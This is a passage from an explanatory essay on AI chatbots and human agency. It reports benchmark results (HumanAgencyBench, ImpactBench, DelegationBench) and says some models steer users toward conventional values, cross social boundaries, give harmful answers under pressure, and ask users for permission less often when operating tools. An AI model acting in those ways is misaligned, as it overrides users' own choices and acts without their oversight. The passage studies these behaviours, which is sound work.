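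Sometimes a verdict is the better answer. If the friend had written "Go out on Saturday and I'll hurt you", a chatbot would distort the situation more by offering several gentle readings than by calling it a threat. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that immediate safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis. A chatbot could reasonably be firm about what the evidence supports and leave the rest open, including nearly everything about what a curt text message means.

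### How often models ask and defer

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency. They used a language model to write thousands of imaginary user messages and kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model scored the 25 models' answers by subtracting points for faults. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

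| Behaviour | What the user's message contained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the user's values | A choice between an unusual value and a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1 |
| Correcting misinformation | One false claim among many true ones | 39.6 |
| Deferring important decisions | A request to make a major life decision | 39.2 |
| Encouraging learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5 |
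| Keeping social boundaries | A proposal that the chatbot become, say, a partner or adviser | 33.0 |
| Asking clarifying questions | A question that lacked crucial information | 24.2 |

The average score for clarifying questions doesn't show how much newer models changed. Twelve older models scored below 10, while four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81. All 25 models are now out of date, so the averages are a poor guide to current chatbots. Some newer models also did worse at keeping social boundaries. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24.

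For major life decisions, the typical answer was hesitant but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving these decisions to the user, with an average of 59.5, and xAI's scored lowest, with 17.8. But when users had an unusual value, such as caring more about palindromes than money, Anthropic's models were the most likely to steer them towards the conventional choice. A chatbot can therefore leave a decision to the user and still push them towards particular values.

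It is disputable whether these behaviours support agency. In the tests on life decisions, the imaginary users asked the model to decide for them and gave a reason, such as being under stress. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that a chatbot shouldn't make such decisions in a single exchange, but some users might, on reflection, endorse getting a recommendation. The 468 people who rated a sample of the answers often disagreed with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and warn developers not to treat its scores as targets.

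More recent tests use longer conversations. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) simulated teenagers and adults in 48,540 six-turn conversations with ten leading models. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of the tests for harm. These figures also cover areas such as privacy and physical health, so they don't measure agency alone. The simulated users also put pressure on the models, so harmful answers are probably less common in ordinary use. When experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the automated one in 83 per cent of cases.

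All these tests score what a model writes in conversation, but models increasingly act for their users too. *DelegationBench* (2026) presents 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the user could undo a deletion. Every model tested chose to ask the user less often when it was operating tools than when it was only judging whether someone should ask. A chatbot that offers careful readings of the friend's message may therefore check with the user less often once it can send the reply itself.
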